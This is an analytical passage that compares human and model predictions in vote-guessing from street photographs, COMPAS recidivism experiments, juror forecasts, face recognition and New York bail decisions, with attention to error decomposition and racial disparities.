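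Someone can interpret a photograph sensibly and still guess wrong, since it might show the one house with a large Trump flag in a neighbourhood that voted heavily for Biden. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues wanted to know how often people's guesses differ from those of the best possible predictor, which would see the same photograph and guess "Trump" whenever the probability of a Trump majority is above 50%.

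Nobody knows that probability, so they estimated it in two steps. They first trained a neural network to predict the vote from 52,025 other Street View scenes. They then fitted a logistic regression to some of the quiz scenes, with two inputs:

probability of a Trump majority = logistic(α + β₁ × network's prediction + β₂ × share of readers who guessed Trump)

The benchmark for judging readers includes the readers' guesses because the best predictor should use everything that anyone can get from the photograph, and the crowd might notice things that the network misses. Both weights were clearly above zero (22.2 for the network and 2.0 for the readers), so each input contained information that the other lacked. Adding the readers' guesses to the network raised accuracy slightly, from about 74.0% to about 75.2%.

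The team also checked that the network's probabilities matched actual votes. For example, about 30% of the scenes it rated at 30% came from places that had voted for Trump. The network's accuracy levelled off before it had used all its training scenes, which suggests that more scenes of the same kind would not have helped much.

### Shared bias, inconsistency and irreducible error

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues used an estimate of the best predictor to divide up the readers' errors. They adapted a method that computer scientists use for learning algorithms, which compares many models trained on different samples with the majority vote of those models. They treated each reader as one trained model. The figures come from 2,000 scenes set aside for the final test.

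| Who guesses | Accuracy | Points lost | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reader | 62.7% | 8.0 | Inconsistency: readers disagree about the same scene |
| Majority of readers | 70.7% | 4.5 | Shared bias: most readers make the same avoidable mistake |
| Estimated best predictor | 75.2% | 24.8 | Irreducible error: the photograph does not settle the answer |

Each loss is the difference between a row's accuracy and the accuracy in the next row, or 100% for the last row. The losses add up to the 37.3% of guesses that were wrong. Two thirds of that total was unavoidable, and inconsistency accounted for nearly twice as much of the avoidable part as shared bias did.

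The figure for inconsistency is the net effect of disagreement among readers. If 60% of readers get a scene right, the majority is right but a randomly chosen reader is right only 60% of the time, so disagreement lowers accuracy. If only 40% get it right, the majority is wrong and disagreement raises accuracy. Disagreement lowered accuracy overall because the majority was right more often than not.

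Part of the shared bias was a general tendency to guess Trump. A majority of readers guessed Trump for 56.7% of the test scenes, but he had won only 44.9% of them. When the team raised the share of readers needed for a "Trump" verdict until the number of such verdicts was correct, the crowd's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 72.1%, recovering 1.4 of the 4.5 points. The other 3.1 must come from ranking the scenes in the wrong order, which can happen when readers misread features.

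The three kinds of error call for different remedies. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues give the example of doctors reading medical images. If the doctors mostly disagree with one another, second opinions will help. If they share a bias, they need retraining, or an automated system may do better. If the images are uninformative, the patient needs a different kind of scan. Similarly, a hiring panel helps offset one recruiter's bad day, but it won't correct a tendency to overrate a certain kind of degree if all its members share it.

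The 4.5 points are a lower bound on the shared bias, because no model can beat the best possible predictor on average, and a worse model makes people look less biased than they are. If the best predictor were right 78% of the time, the irreducible error would be 22 points instead of 24.8, and the shared bias would be 7.3 points instead of 4.5. The loss from inconsistency would stay at 8.0, since it depends only on comparisons between readers. With 2,000 test scenes, chance could also move the estimate by about a point in either direction.

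The bound covers only what the photographs contain. It would overstate the readers' misjudgement if some of them did not look at the whole scene or misunderstood the quiz. The readers chose to take part, and the newspaper collected no information about who they were, so their particular mistakes may not be typical of Americans in general.

### Pickup trucks and open sky

The team first looked through the worst cases to see what had misled people. In 21 of the test scenes, the model estimated the chance of a Trump majority at below 20%, but more than 60% of readers guessed Trump. The model's estimates were right for the group as a whole, since only 19% had voted for Trump. Pickup trucks appeared in 15 of the 21 scenes (71%), compared with 41 of 100 scenes picked at random. All 21 had wide stretches of open sky with no buildings in the way. There were no opposite cases, in which the model strongly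 predicted Trump and most readers were confident of Biden.

Some readers told the newspaper that pickup trucks were a clear sign of conservative politics. Others thought the same of American flags, though neighbourhoods with prominent flags split evenly between the candidates.

Twenty-one scenes are not many, so the team also ran a more systematic test on all of them. It had three steps:

1. They fitted a curve showing what share of readers typically guessed Trump at each level of the model's probability.
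2. For each scene, they subtracted that typical share from the actual share. What remains, the residual, is positive if the scene drew more Trump guesses than other scenes with the same probability.
3. They trained a second neural network to predict the residual from the photograph.

The second network's predictions correlated at 0.53 with the actual residuals, so something visible in the scenes was swaying readers in a consistent direction, beyond any response to the true probability. To identify it, the team covered one small square of a scene at a time with grey and recorded how the prediction changed. Patches of sky and roads without kerbs pushed the prediction toward Trump. Both are signs of a thinly populated area, and among scenes with the same estimated probability, readers were more likely to guess Trump where fewer people lived.

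Sparse neighbourhoods and neighbourhoods with trucks may well vote for Trump more often. The model's probability already accounts for that, so the residual measures only the part of readers' reactions that the votes do not justify.

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues conclude that readers made too much of trucks and open space. That is the natural interpretation, but readers could produce the same result by overlooking other features. Suppose a truck raises the chance of a Trump majority by 20 percentage points and apartment blocks lower it by 20. A reader who judges trucks perfectly but ignores apartment blocks will be right about a scene with neither and 20 points too high about a scene with both, although the two scenes have the same true probability. The residual will then be higher for the scene with the truck, so trucks will seem to be the problem when the error comes from ignoring the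 apartment blocks. The test finds the scenes that mislead people, but it can't always show whether they overweighted what they noticed or overlooked what they should have noticed. Someone retraining them would want to know which.

### Why simpler comparisons go wrong

A more obvious method is to train one model to predict people's guesses and another to predict the outcome, and see where they differ. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues tried this. The model that predicted votes relied more on stretches of road, especially two-lane highways with double yellow lines, than the one that predicted guesses.

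Such a difference is hard to interpret. One model predicts a share of readers and the other a margin of votes, so if covering a truck changes the first by 0.10 and the second by 0.05, that does not mean readers give trucks twice the weight they deserve. It is also difficult to work out what even one neural network responds to, and this comparison involves two, each with its own errors. The comparison also assumes that the outcome model predicts better than the people do. If the people know something the model doesn't capture, they may be right to depart from it. The two-step method largely avoids this problem because its benchmark includes the people's guesses, and the team could check that the benchmark outperformed the people.

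Another shortcut is to train one model to predict the difference between people's guesses and the actual result. This fails even when people guess as well as possible. Suppose 70% of scenes with cars come from places that voted for Trump, compared with 20% of scenes without cars, and the photographs contain no other clue. The best policy is to guess Trump when, and only when, there is a car. People who follow it will overestimate Trump's share by 30 points on scenes with cars and underestimate it by 20 points on the rest. In a model trained on those differences, cars would predict people's errors, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that people rely on cars too much.

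If the same method were used on defendants or patients, neither the 4.5 points of shared bias nor the list of misleading features would reveal a gap between groups, because shared mistakes could fall evenly on everyone or almost entirely on one group. A researcher would have to compare cases with the same estimated probability to see whether people judge one group more harshly. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues point to earlier work on police searches in New York that did much the same with race, comparing pedestrians who had the same estimated risk of carrying contraband.

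They developed their own method for data in which every outcome is known, and they leave adapting it to selective labels for later work.

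## Tests of people and models on the same cases

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues could score millions of guesses because every street in the newspaper's quiz had a known vote. Good records of what defendants did after their arrest are harder to find, and most experiments on predicting crime use the data ProPublica published from its investigation of COMPAS. The data cover 7,214 people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They include each person's COMPAS score, age, sex, race and criminal history, and whether police arrested the person again within two years. In the usual experiment, volunteers read short descriptions of some of these people and predict who will reoffend. Researchers then compare the volunteers' predictions with those of COMPAS or of a regression fitted to the remaining records.

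### Online volunteers against COMPAS

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid ran the best-known test in 2018. They drew 1,000 defendants at random, divided them into sets of 50, and recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Twenty people judged each set. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (Mallari, Inkpen and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the wording of the descriptions, each a single paragraph giving the defendant's sex and age, the charge and its seriousness, the number of earlier adult convictions, and the number of juvenile charges. Participants answered yes or no and immediately learned whether they were right. They earned $1, plus $5 if they got at least 65% right. Another 400 people did the same task with the defendant's race added.

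*Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2019) reports that individual volunteers in the first group were right 62% of the time on average, with scores ranging from 38% to 80%. Dressel and Farid mostly reported the majority verdict of the 20 people who judged each defendant, which was right 67.0% of the time. COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

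The next table shows the errors by race when volunteers did not know the defendant's race. "Wrongly flagged" is the share of non-reoffenders whom the volunteers or COMPAS predicted to reoffend. "Missed" is the share of reoffenders whom they predicted not to reoffend. These error rates come from PBS's *Criminal Sentencing Algorithm No More Accurate Than Random People on the Internet* (2018). The last two columns combine them with the rearrest rates among the 1,000 defendants, which Mallari and colleagues give as 57% for Black defendants and 37% for white ones.

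| | Wrongly flagged, Black | Wrongly flagged, white | Missed, Black | Missed, white | All flagged, Black | All flagged, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of volunteers | 37.1% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 40.3% | 56% | 39% |
| COMPAS | 40.4% | 25.4% | 30.9% | 47.9% | 57% | 35% |
| Actual rearrests | – | – | – | – | 57% | 37% |

The volunteers' errors have the same lopsided pattern that ProPublica found in COMPAS. But the gap between groups is about 17 points for the volunteers, smaller than the 21.5 points for COMPAS and the 20 points in the arrest records. By either benchmark, the volunteers added no bias against Black defendants on these cases.

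Individual volunteers were a good deal harsher than their majority votes suggest. When Mallari and colleagues recalculated the results from individual answers, they found that volunteers had wrongly flagged 46.7% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 31.1% of white ones. Those rates imply that the average volunteer flagged about 59% of all Black defendants and 41% of all white ones. Both figures are higher than the share who actually reoffended, but the gap of 18 or 19 points between them is no wider than the actual gap in reoffending.

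Each of these figures could be off by several points. Mallari and colleagues repeated the experiment with new volunteers and found no significant difference in overall accuracy or error rates, but the gap between the rates at which Black and white defendants were wrongly flagged fell from 15.6 percentage points to 9.2.

In Dartmouth's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral* (2018), Dressel says the errors are lopsided because Black Americans are more likely to have prior crimes on their record. A volunteer or formula that predicts from that record will flag more Black defendants, including more of those who never reoffend. If uneven policing lengthened some of those records, the volunteers passed on the same inherited bias that a model would.

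### When volunteers know the defendant's race

Telling volunteers the defendant's race changed very little overall. The accuracy of their majority vote went from 67.0% to 66.5%, the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flagged from 32.3% to 32.4%, and the share of reoffenders it missed from 33.8% to 34.7%. The lopsided errors also appeared when volunteers weren't told the defendant's race, so the race label can't have caused them.

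Totals like these could still hide a shift, because harsher answers about Black defendants and milder ones about white defendants would cancel out. To check for one, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, turned the 20 answers about each defendant into a score out of 10. When volunteers were shown race, white defendants scored 0.16 lower and everyone else 0.14 higher. Showing race therefore widened the gap between the two groups by 0.3 points, or about 3 percentage points in the share of volunteers predicting a new crime.

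That effect is small, and it comes from comparing two different sets of volunteers. Another table in the same paper shows the opposite, with the difference in wrongful flags between Black and white defendants falling from 20 points to 9 when volunteers know the defendants' race. The 20-point difference is hard to trust because it is twice the difference in PBS's figures for the same experiment.

Mallari and colleagues suspected that people too easily overlooked a defendant's race when it was one word in a block of text. They assigned 1,600 volunteers to see no race information, a race label, a photograph, or both the label and the photograph. The photographs came from a research database and showed other people who matched each defendant's age, race and sex, but volunteers were not told this until afterwards. Neither the label nor the photograph made a significant difference on its own. Volunteers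 who saw both predicted reoffending for 53.1% of defendants, compared with 54.7% for those who saw neither.

The whole effect of racial cues came from women judging Black defendants more leniently. The team had expected the cues to make people harsher toward Black defendants. Women predicted reoffending for 63.3% of Black defendants when given no race information and for 59.2% when given a label and photograph. The rate they predicted for white defendants barely changed.

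Black and white defendants in this experiment had different records, so Mallari and colleagues ran a second one with another 1,600 people. Each profile appeared once with a Black face and label, once with a white face and label, and once with neither. Volunteers predicted reoffending 54.0% of the time when the profile was Black and 55.0% when it was white. The difference was again significant among women (55.7% against 57.0%) but not among men.

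This is the cleanest test of whether people put weight on race itself, and race shifted the volunteers' answers by about one point in Black defendants' favour. The volunteers' inconsistency was far larger, as their answers to different versions of the same profile agreed only about 75% of the time.

The result may not carry over to settings where race is less conspicuous. Volunteers who see a face and a race label beside every crime can guess what the researchers are studying, and may compensate to avoid seeming prejudiced. The effect of showing any photograph at all is also unclear. Volunteers were harshest in the first experiment when they saw no photograph, but most lenient in the second when an "Image Unavailable" icon replaced the photograph.

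### Where people and COMPAS disagree

The volunteers and COMPAS had similar accuracy, but they could have been right about different defendants. Tan and colleagues sorted the 1,000 defendants by whether the volunteers, COMPAS, both or neither judged them correctly.

| | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.0% |
| Only COMPAS right | 16.2% |
| Only the volunteers right | 15.9% |
| Both wrong | 18.9% |

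The easy cases were extreme ones. Defendants whom people and models both correctly flagged had an average of 7.9 prior convictions and were about 30 years old, while those whom both correctly cleared had an average of 0.34 and were about 40.

Tan and colleagues trained simple models to reproduce the volunteers' and COMPAS's scores from the defendants' features, to find out what drove the disagreements. Prior convictions had the most influence on both sets of scores, followed by age. But the volunteers gave more weight than COMPAS did to prior convictions and to whether the charge was a felony. They tended to rate as high risk people over 32 with a handful of convictions whom COMPAS rated low, and to rate as low risk people with no convictions whom COMPAS rated high.

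Giving more weight to prior convictions should widen the racial gap, since Black defendants have more of them. Yet the volunteers' gap was narrower than COMPAS's, so part of COMPAS's gap must have another source, possibly age. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger, and COMPAS gives age more weight relative to convictions than the volunteers did.

It is also unclear whether the volunteers were wrong to rely on convictions as they did. When they and COMPAS disagreed, each was right about equally often, and neither predicted reoffending well. In these cases, COMPAS ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 49% of the time, and the volunteers did so 56% of the time. Tan and colleagues then built models that combined both scores with the defendants' features. The best reached 60%, compared with 59% for a model without COMPAS, a difference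 well within the margin of error.

### Feedback, rare crimes and longer files

Dressel and Farid's set-up made the task easier for the volunteers, who saw a handful of relevant facts, learned the outcome immediately after each case, and judged a group in which nearly half reoffended. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues varied all three conditions with 645 new participants, who gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The next table shows how often people and models were right about the same 1,000 Broward defendants, counting any probability above 50% as a yes.

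| Outcome | Share of defendants | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Regression on the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| New arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

The top row roughly reproduces the original result. In the bottom row, participants did much worse, although the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare the outcome was. Predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would have been correct 89% of the time. Participants without feedback were wrong in 40% of their answers. Missed violent offenders can account for at most 11 of those 40 percentage points, so at least 29% of their answers wrongly predicted violence.

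*Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* describes this as a natural mistake, because people assume that someone who was recently violent will be violent again, but most such people are not. Judges make predictions under conditions similar to the no-feedback condition, because they seldom learn what happened to the people they sentenced.

Such exaggeration can create bias between groups, depending on its form. Suppose the true risk of violence is 15% in one group and 7% in another. A judge who adds 20 points to everyone's risk leaves the gap at 8 points. If she triples every risk, the gap grows to 24 points, even if she never considers anyone's group. Lin and colleagues report accuracy for defendants as a whole, so their results can't distinguish between these two mistakes.

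Models also benefited more than people from longer descriptions of offenders. For two other sets of offenders, Lin and colleagues had scores from a widely used risk questionnaire, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). Some participants saw a few basic facts, while others read longer descriptions covering ten areas of the offender's life, including work, friends and drinking. The extra detail hardly helped people, but it helped a regression rank offenders more accurately. In one set, 58% of the offenders who went back to prison were in the half that participants with the long descriptions considered riskiest. The figure was 80% for the regression and 74% for the questionnaire.

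Scientific American reported in 2020 that researchers from the earlier study contested these findings. The dispute is about accuracy. People who ignore useful details do not necessarily treat groups differently, though they might if those details would have corrected a false impression of one group.

Bansak had already found a similar weakness in the original experiment. He fitted two models to the same seven facts that the volunteers saw, a logistic regression and a more flexible model made of many small decision trees. The models' yes-or-no answers were at best slightly more accurate than the volunteers' majority vote. He then treated the share of volunteers who said yes as a probability and averaged the squared difference between it and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% for everyone would score 0.25. The volunteers scored 0.240 and the models about 0.21.

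As a crowd, the volunteers were overconfident, with too many near-unanimous verdicts. This criticism is slightly unfair, as Bansak partly concedes, because nobody had asked them for probabilities.

### Balancing the cases and the panel

Biswas, Kolczynska and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data*, changed the mix of respondents and defendants used in earlier surveys. Half the respondents were Black and half white, and each judged a set of Broward descriptions balanced by race and by whether the defendant had reoffended. Respondents got no feedback. Their predictions were less accurate than those in earlier surveys, but their rates of wrongful flags and missed reoffenders differed considerably less by the defendant's race.

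Biswas and colleagues credit the balanced sets and the lack of feedback. Balancing does not automatically equalise these rates, because each rate covers only people with the same outcome. Either balancing or some difference in the respondents must have changed how people judged. The lack of feedback seems the weaker explanation, because Mallari and colleagues' volunteers without feedback wrongly flagged Black defendants 10.8 points more often than white ones, while the volunteers in their replication, who had feedback, did so 9.2 points more often.

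Both Black and white respondents slightly favoured defendants of their own race. These preferences largely offset each other in a balanced panel, but ordinary online samples are far from balanced. In Mallari and colleagues' first experiment, for example, 76.5% of volunteers were white and 7.3% were Black. An own-race preference should therefore have hurt Black defendants, but the volunteers were, if anything, more lenient when they could see that a defendant was Black. Both effects are small, so the conflict may not mean much.

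Biswas and colleagues also trained two statistical models, one on balanced data and one on unbalanced data. The model trained on balanced data was substantially fairer. The result of comparing people with a model can therefore depend on the choice of training data.

### Jurors and faces

Lawyers in expensive American trials sometimes hire consultants to predict how potential jurors lean. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026) compared three such consultants with two models. Mock jurors filled in a questionnaire about their background and attitudes, read a summary of a wrongful-dismissal case, and gave a verdict. The models learned from 273 jurors. The consultants and models then predicted the verdicts of another 137 from the same questionnaire answers.

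The consultants' majority vote was right 69.3% of the time, and the better model 81.8%. The paper's error rates imply that always guessing the more common verdict would have been right about 57% of the time, so the consultants had some skill. The label is unusually good because it is each juror's own verdict, which is what the consultants and models were trying to predict. But Murthy and colleagues left comparisons between groups of jurors for later research, so nobody knows whether the consultants' extra errors fell more heavily on one race or sex. That question is more pressing because American law forbids lawyers to exclude jurors on either ground.

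Face recognition allows a direct comparison of how accuracy differs between groups for people and for models. In *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021) tested 545 people and a range of models on the same two tasks, deciding whether two photographs showed the same person and finding a person among nine faces. Every face in a question had the same sex and skin type, so neither people nor models could rule out candidates on those grounds. The team also checked the photographs by hand, because existing datasets contained wrong names and duplicate pictures.

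People and academic models both did worse on women and on people with darker skin. The models were much more accurate overall, but any disparity they showed was about as large as the human one. People also did better with faces that resembled their own.

Compared with the academic models, people added little bias. Commercial systems made so few errors that Dooley and colleagues could find no major disparities in them, so the human disparity looks like added bias by comparison. *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (Roddel, 2026) describes a newer study of 4,000 people, in which accuracy still depended on the race of both the viewer and the face. The systems in that study were also less accurate on races that were scarce in their training data.

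Language models showed more bias than people when guessing earnings from photographs and in the hiring game with four invented peoples, but neither test asked both people and models to predict what happened to a particular person. Giving a language model the Broward descriptions would allow that comparison, but the data have been public since 2016, so its training data might have included the outcomes.

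### How closely the two sides match

Volunteers who spend ten minutes assessing 50 strangers are a poor stand-in for judges, because they have no legal training and no experience of what happens to people after sentencing. But their bonus depends only on accuracy, so their answers are closer to pure estimates of risk than a judge's sentence is.

The short descriptions also leave out everything a judge would learn in the courtroom. The closest substitute in any of the experiments is a blurred photograph of someone other than the defendant. The experiments therefore can't show how much a defendant's manner helps a judge predict or how much it prejudices her.

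The tests also score both people and models against rearrest, which is a flawed measure of reoffending. A volunteer who gave less weight to past convictions because she suspected heavy policing might correctly predict whether someone would reoffend and still lose her bonus.

COMPAS is particularly hard to compare with the volunteers because the two used different information. Its score comes from a questionnaire the volunteers never saw, although, according to PBS, its developer told reporters that only six items bear on the risk of reoffending. The volunteers knew the current charge and learned from Broward outcomes as they went along. Comparing them with COMPAS indicates what would happen to the gap if they replaced the software, but it can't establish whether they misused the facts they were given. Testing that requires a model fitted to the same facts.

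| Comparison | Same facts about each case? | Known outcomes people learned from | Known outcomes the model learned from | Compares groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressel and Farid's volunteers and COMPAS | No | Up to 50 | None from this experiment | Yes |
| The same volunteers and Bansak's models | Yes | Up to 50 | 6,214 | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues' participants and regression, Broward cases | Yes | None, or up to 50 | 6,214 | No |
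| Murthy and colleagues' consultants and models | Yes | None | 273 | No |
| Dooley and colleagues' participants and academic models | Yes | None | Large sets of other faces | Yes |

Even in the matched comparisons, the model has far more cases to learn from than the volunteers do. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out how well anyone could use the file, since the model then serves as the benchmark. But it is a harsh test of human judgement, because the volunteers lack an experienced professional's years of cases.

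Among the crime experiments in the table, only Bansak's comparison both gives people and models the same facts and reports results by race. With a cut-off of 50%, his models made the same kinds of errors as the volunteers, wrongly flagging Black defendants more often and missing white reoffenders more often. A formula that does not use race produces this pattern from seven facts in the file, so the pattern in the volunteers' answers is not evidence that they added prejudice.

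## Judges' decisions when many outcomes are never seen

Bail judges' decisions are harder to check than volunteers' answers about the Broward defendants. Records show which of those defendants were arrested again, so researchers can check every answer, but nobody learns what the people a judge detains would have done if released. Most of the strongest evidence about judges comes from New York City, where the way courts assign cases partly gets around this problem.

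### The outcomes that detention hides

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose a judge hears 200 cases, and all the defendants are of the same race. Half of them have missed one earlier court date, and the other half have missed five.

| Earlier missed dates | Released | Released, then missed court | Detained | Detained who would have missed court |
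|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 12 | 40 | Unknown |
| Five | 50 | 30 | 50 | Unknown |

Of the 60 released defendants with one earlier missed date, 20% missed court again. A model trained on these records would predict 20% for anyone with that history, but the judge may have detained the 40 she thought least reliable. Depending on what those 40 would have done, the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 12% to 52%. This selective labels problem affects both evaluation of the judge and training of a model. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the system researchers hope to improve.

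Random assignment narrows the range. New York rotates its judges through arraignment shifts, so the judge a defendant gets depends mostly on when and where the police made the arrest. Strict and lenient judges who work the same shifts therefore see similar people. Suppose a lenient colleague hears 100 defendants with one earlier missed court date and releases 95, of whom 24 miss court. Between none and all of the other five would have missed it too, so 24 to 29 of the 100 would miss court if all were released. Apart from chance, the same should be true of the strict judge's 100 defendants. Twelve of those she released missed court, so 12 to 17 of the 40 she detained would have done so, or 30% to 42.5%.

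The calculation depends on the two judges having similar defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) tested this in New York by checking whether defendants' recorded features predicted how lenient their judge was. Within the same court and shift, there was no statistically significant relationship overall, though the result for Black defendants was fairly close to the usual cut-off for significance.

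### What else the judge knows and wants

Even with every outcome on record, a judge who departs from a model may have a good reason, such as information the model lacks. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, and read the notes on 100 decisions that simple models could not reproduce. Some notes contained relevant details missing from the court's database. One defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Two others faced the same charge of assaulting a family member, but one assault was much more severe, and only the defendant in the less severe case was released without having to pay.

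A judge may also have aims that the model does not include. Detention can cost people their jobs and disrupt their families, so she might release a single parent but detain someone else who poses the same risk. Or she may worry much more about violence than missed appointments.

New York is a relatively good place to study because both problems are smaller there. Arnold and colleagues note that the state instructs judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear, whereas most states also have them consider the risk of a new crime. Hearings usually last a few minutes and take place over a video link, which limits what judges can learn from a defendant's manner. Judges also receive a detailed criminal record and a recommendation based on a six-item checklist.

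### A model against New York's judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on the city's bail cases. The model used each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. To compare it with the judges, they started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because those defendants' outcomes are known. If lenient judges release 90 defendants in 100 and stricter judges release 80, the model can pick the ten riskiest of the 90 to detain. Researchers know how the remaining 80 behaved and can compare them with the 80 whom the stricter judges released.

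The model selected defendants for detention better than the stricter judges, who had drawn their extra detentions from across the whole range of predicted risk rather than simply detaining the next-riskiest defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that a rule based on the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. These figures are at the optimistic end because they assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded features.

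In the study by Kleinberg and colleagues, Black defendants made up about 49% of the cases and about 57% of the people whom judges detained. If the model had detained the same number of people based only on predicted risk, the Black share of those detained would have been about 60%. By this benchmark, the judges added no bias to the racial make-up of the jail. The model's predictions were accurate enough, though, that a rule requiring the same release rate for every racial group still cut crime by about 23%. The study's claim that a model could reduce racial disparities depends on adding such a requirement.

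They also trained a second model to predict what judges would decide, instead of what defendants would do. The model captures how a typical judge uses the file and leaves out anything specific to the day, including private information. Replacing the judges with this model improved the decisions, though it should have made them worse if judges made good use of what they saw in court. On balance, then, the judges' departures from their usual practice did harm, which points to inconsistency but not necessarily to bias against one race.

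### Mistakes that private information cannot excuse

Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the decisions of many judges. Rambachan objects that this approach works only if the judges share the same aims and the same private information, and if their aims do not vary with the type of defendant. His own test examines one judge at a time, and it allows for any private information she has about defendants and any dislike she has of defendants of a particular race.

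The strict judge in the table would fail it. Suppose she releases people whenever their risk, judged from the file and everything she sees in court, is below some cut-off. If her estimates are accurate, any group she releases must have an average risk at or below the cut-off, and any group she detains must have one at or above it. The defendants she released despite five missed dates failed to appear 60% of the time, so the cut-off must be at least 60%. Those she detained with one missed date would have failed to appear at most 42.5% of the time, so the cut-off cannot be above 42.5%. No cut-off satisfies both conditions, whatever private information she used to choose people within each row.

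If the judge thought that jail did far more harm to people with five missed court dates, she might knowingly accept a higher risk from them, which would not be a prediction mistake. Rambachan therefore assumes that a history of missed dates affects only her prediction of risk. Under a range of such assumptions, he estimated that at least 20% of New York's judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. The 2022 draft describes these as mistakes about the risk of failing to appear, while the version published in 2024 describes them more broadly as mistakes about misconduct. The figure is a lower bound because a judge can misjudge risk without making decisions that can be shown to be contradictory with the available data.

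The mistakes came in cases involving the predictably safest and the predictably riskiest defendants. Judges underreacted to risk, so they treated these two groups as more alike than they were. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe this kind of prediction as enormously difficult, even for judges with long experience.

None of this shows racial bias, because the test looks for contradictions among defendants of the same race. A judge who predicts perfectly but applies a harsher cut-off to Black defendants would pass it, while one who misreads missed court dates in the same way for everyone would fail. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* nonetheless followed its account of the 20% estimate by remarking that the characteristics in question include race, which could lead to biased outcomes.

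Underreaction could even narrow the gap between groups. Suppose low-risk defendants fail to appear 10% of the time and high-risk ones 50%, and that 30% of one group and 20% of another are high-risk. The groups' average failure rates are then 22% and 18%. A judge who thinks the two risks are 20% and 40% will estimate the averages at 26% and 24%, a gap of two points instead of four.

Rambachan also estimated what would happen if a formula replaced the judges who made these mistakes. Automating only their decisions about the safest and riskiest defendants never did worse than the existing system, and improved a worst-case measure of missed court dates and detention by up to 20%. But automating all their decisions could make that measure up to 25% worse, depending on how one weighs missed court dates against time in jail.

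### Equal risk, unequal release

Arnold and colleagues asked whether New York's judges released white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct at the same rate. Misconduct again means a missed court date or a new arrest. Their sample contains 595,186 cases from late 2008 to late 2013, heard by 268 judges.

Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. To find out how much of that difference reflects risk, Arnold and colleagues estimated what each group's misconduct rate would have been if judges had released everyone, using an approach they later applied to models. For each race, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. Misconduct tends to rise with leniency because lenient judges release riskier people. Extending the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone gives the average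 risk for the whole group. Their most cautious estimate of that average was 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

Of every 100 Black defendants, judges released about 23 who went on to commit misconduct and about 46 who did not. If 43.6 would have committed misconduct and 56.4 would not, judges released 53% of the first group and 82% of the second. The table's rates for white defendants are calculated the same way. The table omits the study's adjustments for court and shift.

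| | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, all defendants | 77% | 70% | 7 points |
| Released, of those who would not commit misconduct | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Released, of those who would commit misconduct | 59% | 53% | 6 points |

After the adjustments, the overall difference was 6.8 points. Between defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the difference was 4.2 points, or 62% of the total, which Arnold and colleagues call the disparate impact of the release decisions. With two other ways of extending the trend, the share was 79%.

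The estimate depends on defendants whose outcomes nobody observed, but only a large difference in risk between the groups would eliminate the disparity. If white risk is 34.6%, Black risk would have to be 51.6%, a gap nearly twice as large as the most cautious estimate. The disparity can also be estimated without the trend, using only the range of outcomes that lenient judges' records allow, as in the invented example. Using the records of judges who release 90% of defendants gives a disparity of 4 to 7 points. Counting only missed court dates gave similar results.

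About 87% of judges released white defendants more often than equally risky Black defendants. The disparity was smaller among newly appointed judges, lenient judges and those who saw more Black defendants. It tended to persist from the first half of a judge's cases to the second, so it isn't just chance variation between caseloads.

A group-blind model can also have a disparate impact, as the same team's later work found, so disparate impact alone does not show that judges add bias. But when Arnold and colleagues adjusted for defendants' records, charges and other recorded features, the 4.2-point disparity shrank by only 0.7 points. A group-blind model gives identical scores to people with identical files, so it could not produce most of the remaining disparity. Unless the adjustment missed some complicated interaction between features, judges were responding to race itself or to something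 they saw that is not in the data. This is the best evidence from New York that judges add something beyond what is in the file.

It can be reconciled with Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that a model would have detained slightly more Black defendants than the judges did if judges put extra weight on race but too little on the risk shown in the file. The extra weight on race widens the racial gap, while underweighting risk narrows it, just as the recruiter's misuse of experience offset part of her extra weight on sex. Rambachan's evidence of underreaction fits this explanation, but nobody has measured both errors for the same New York judges against the same model.

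### Defendants at the margin

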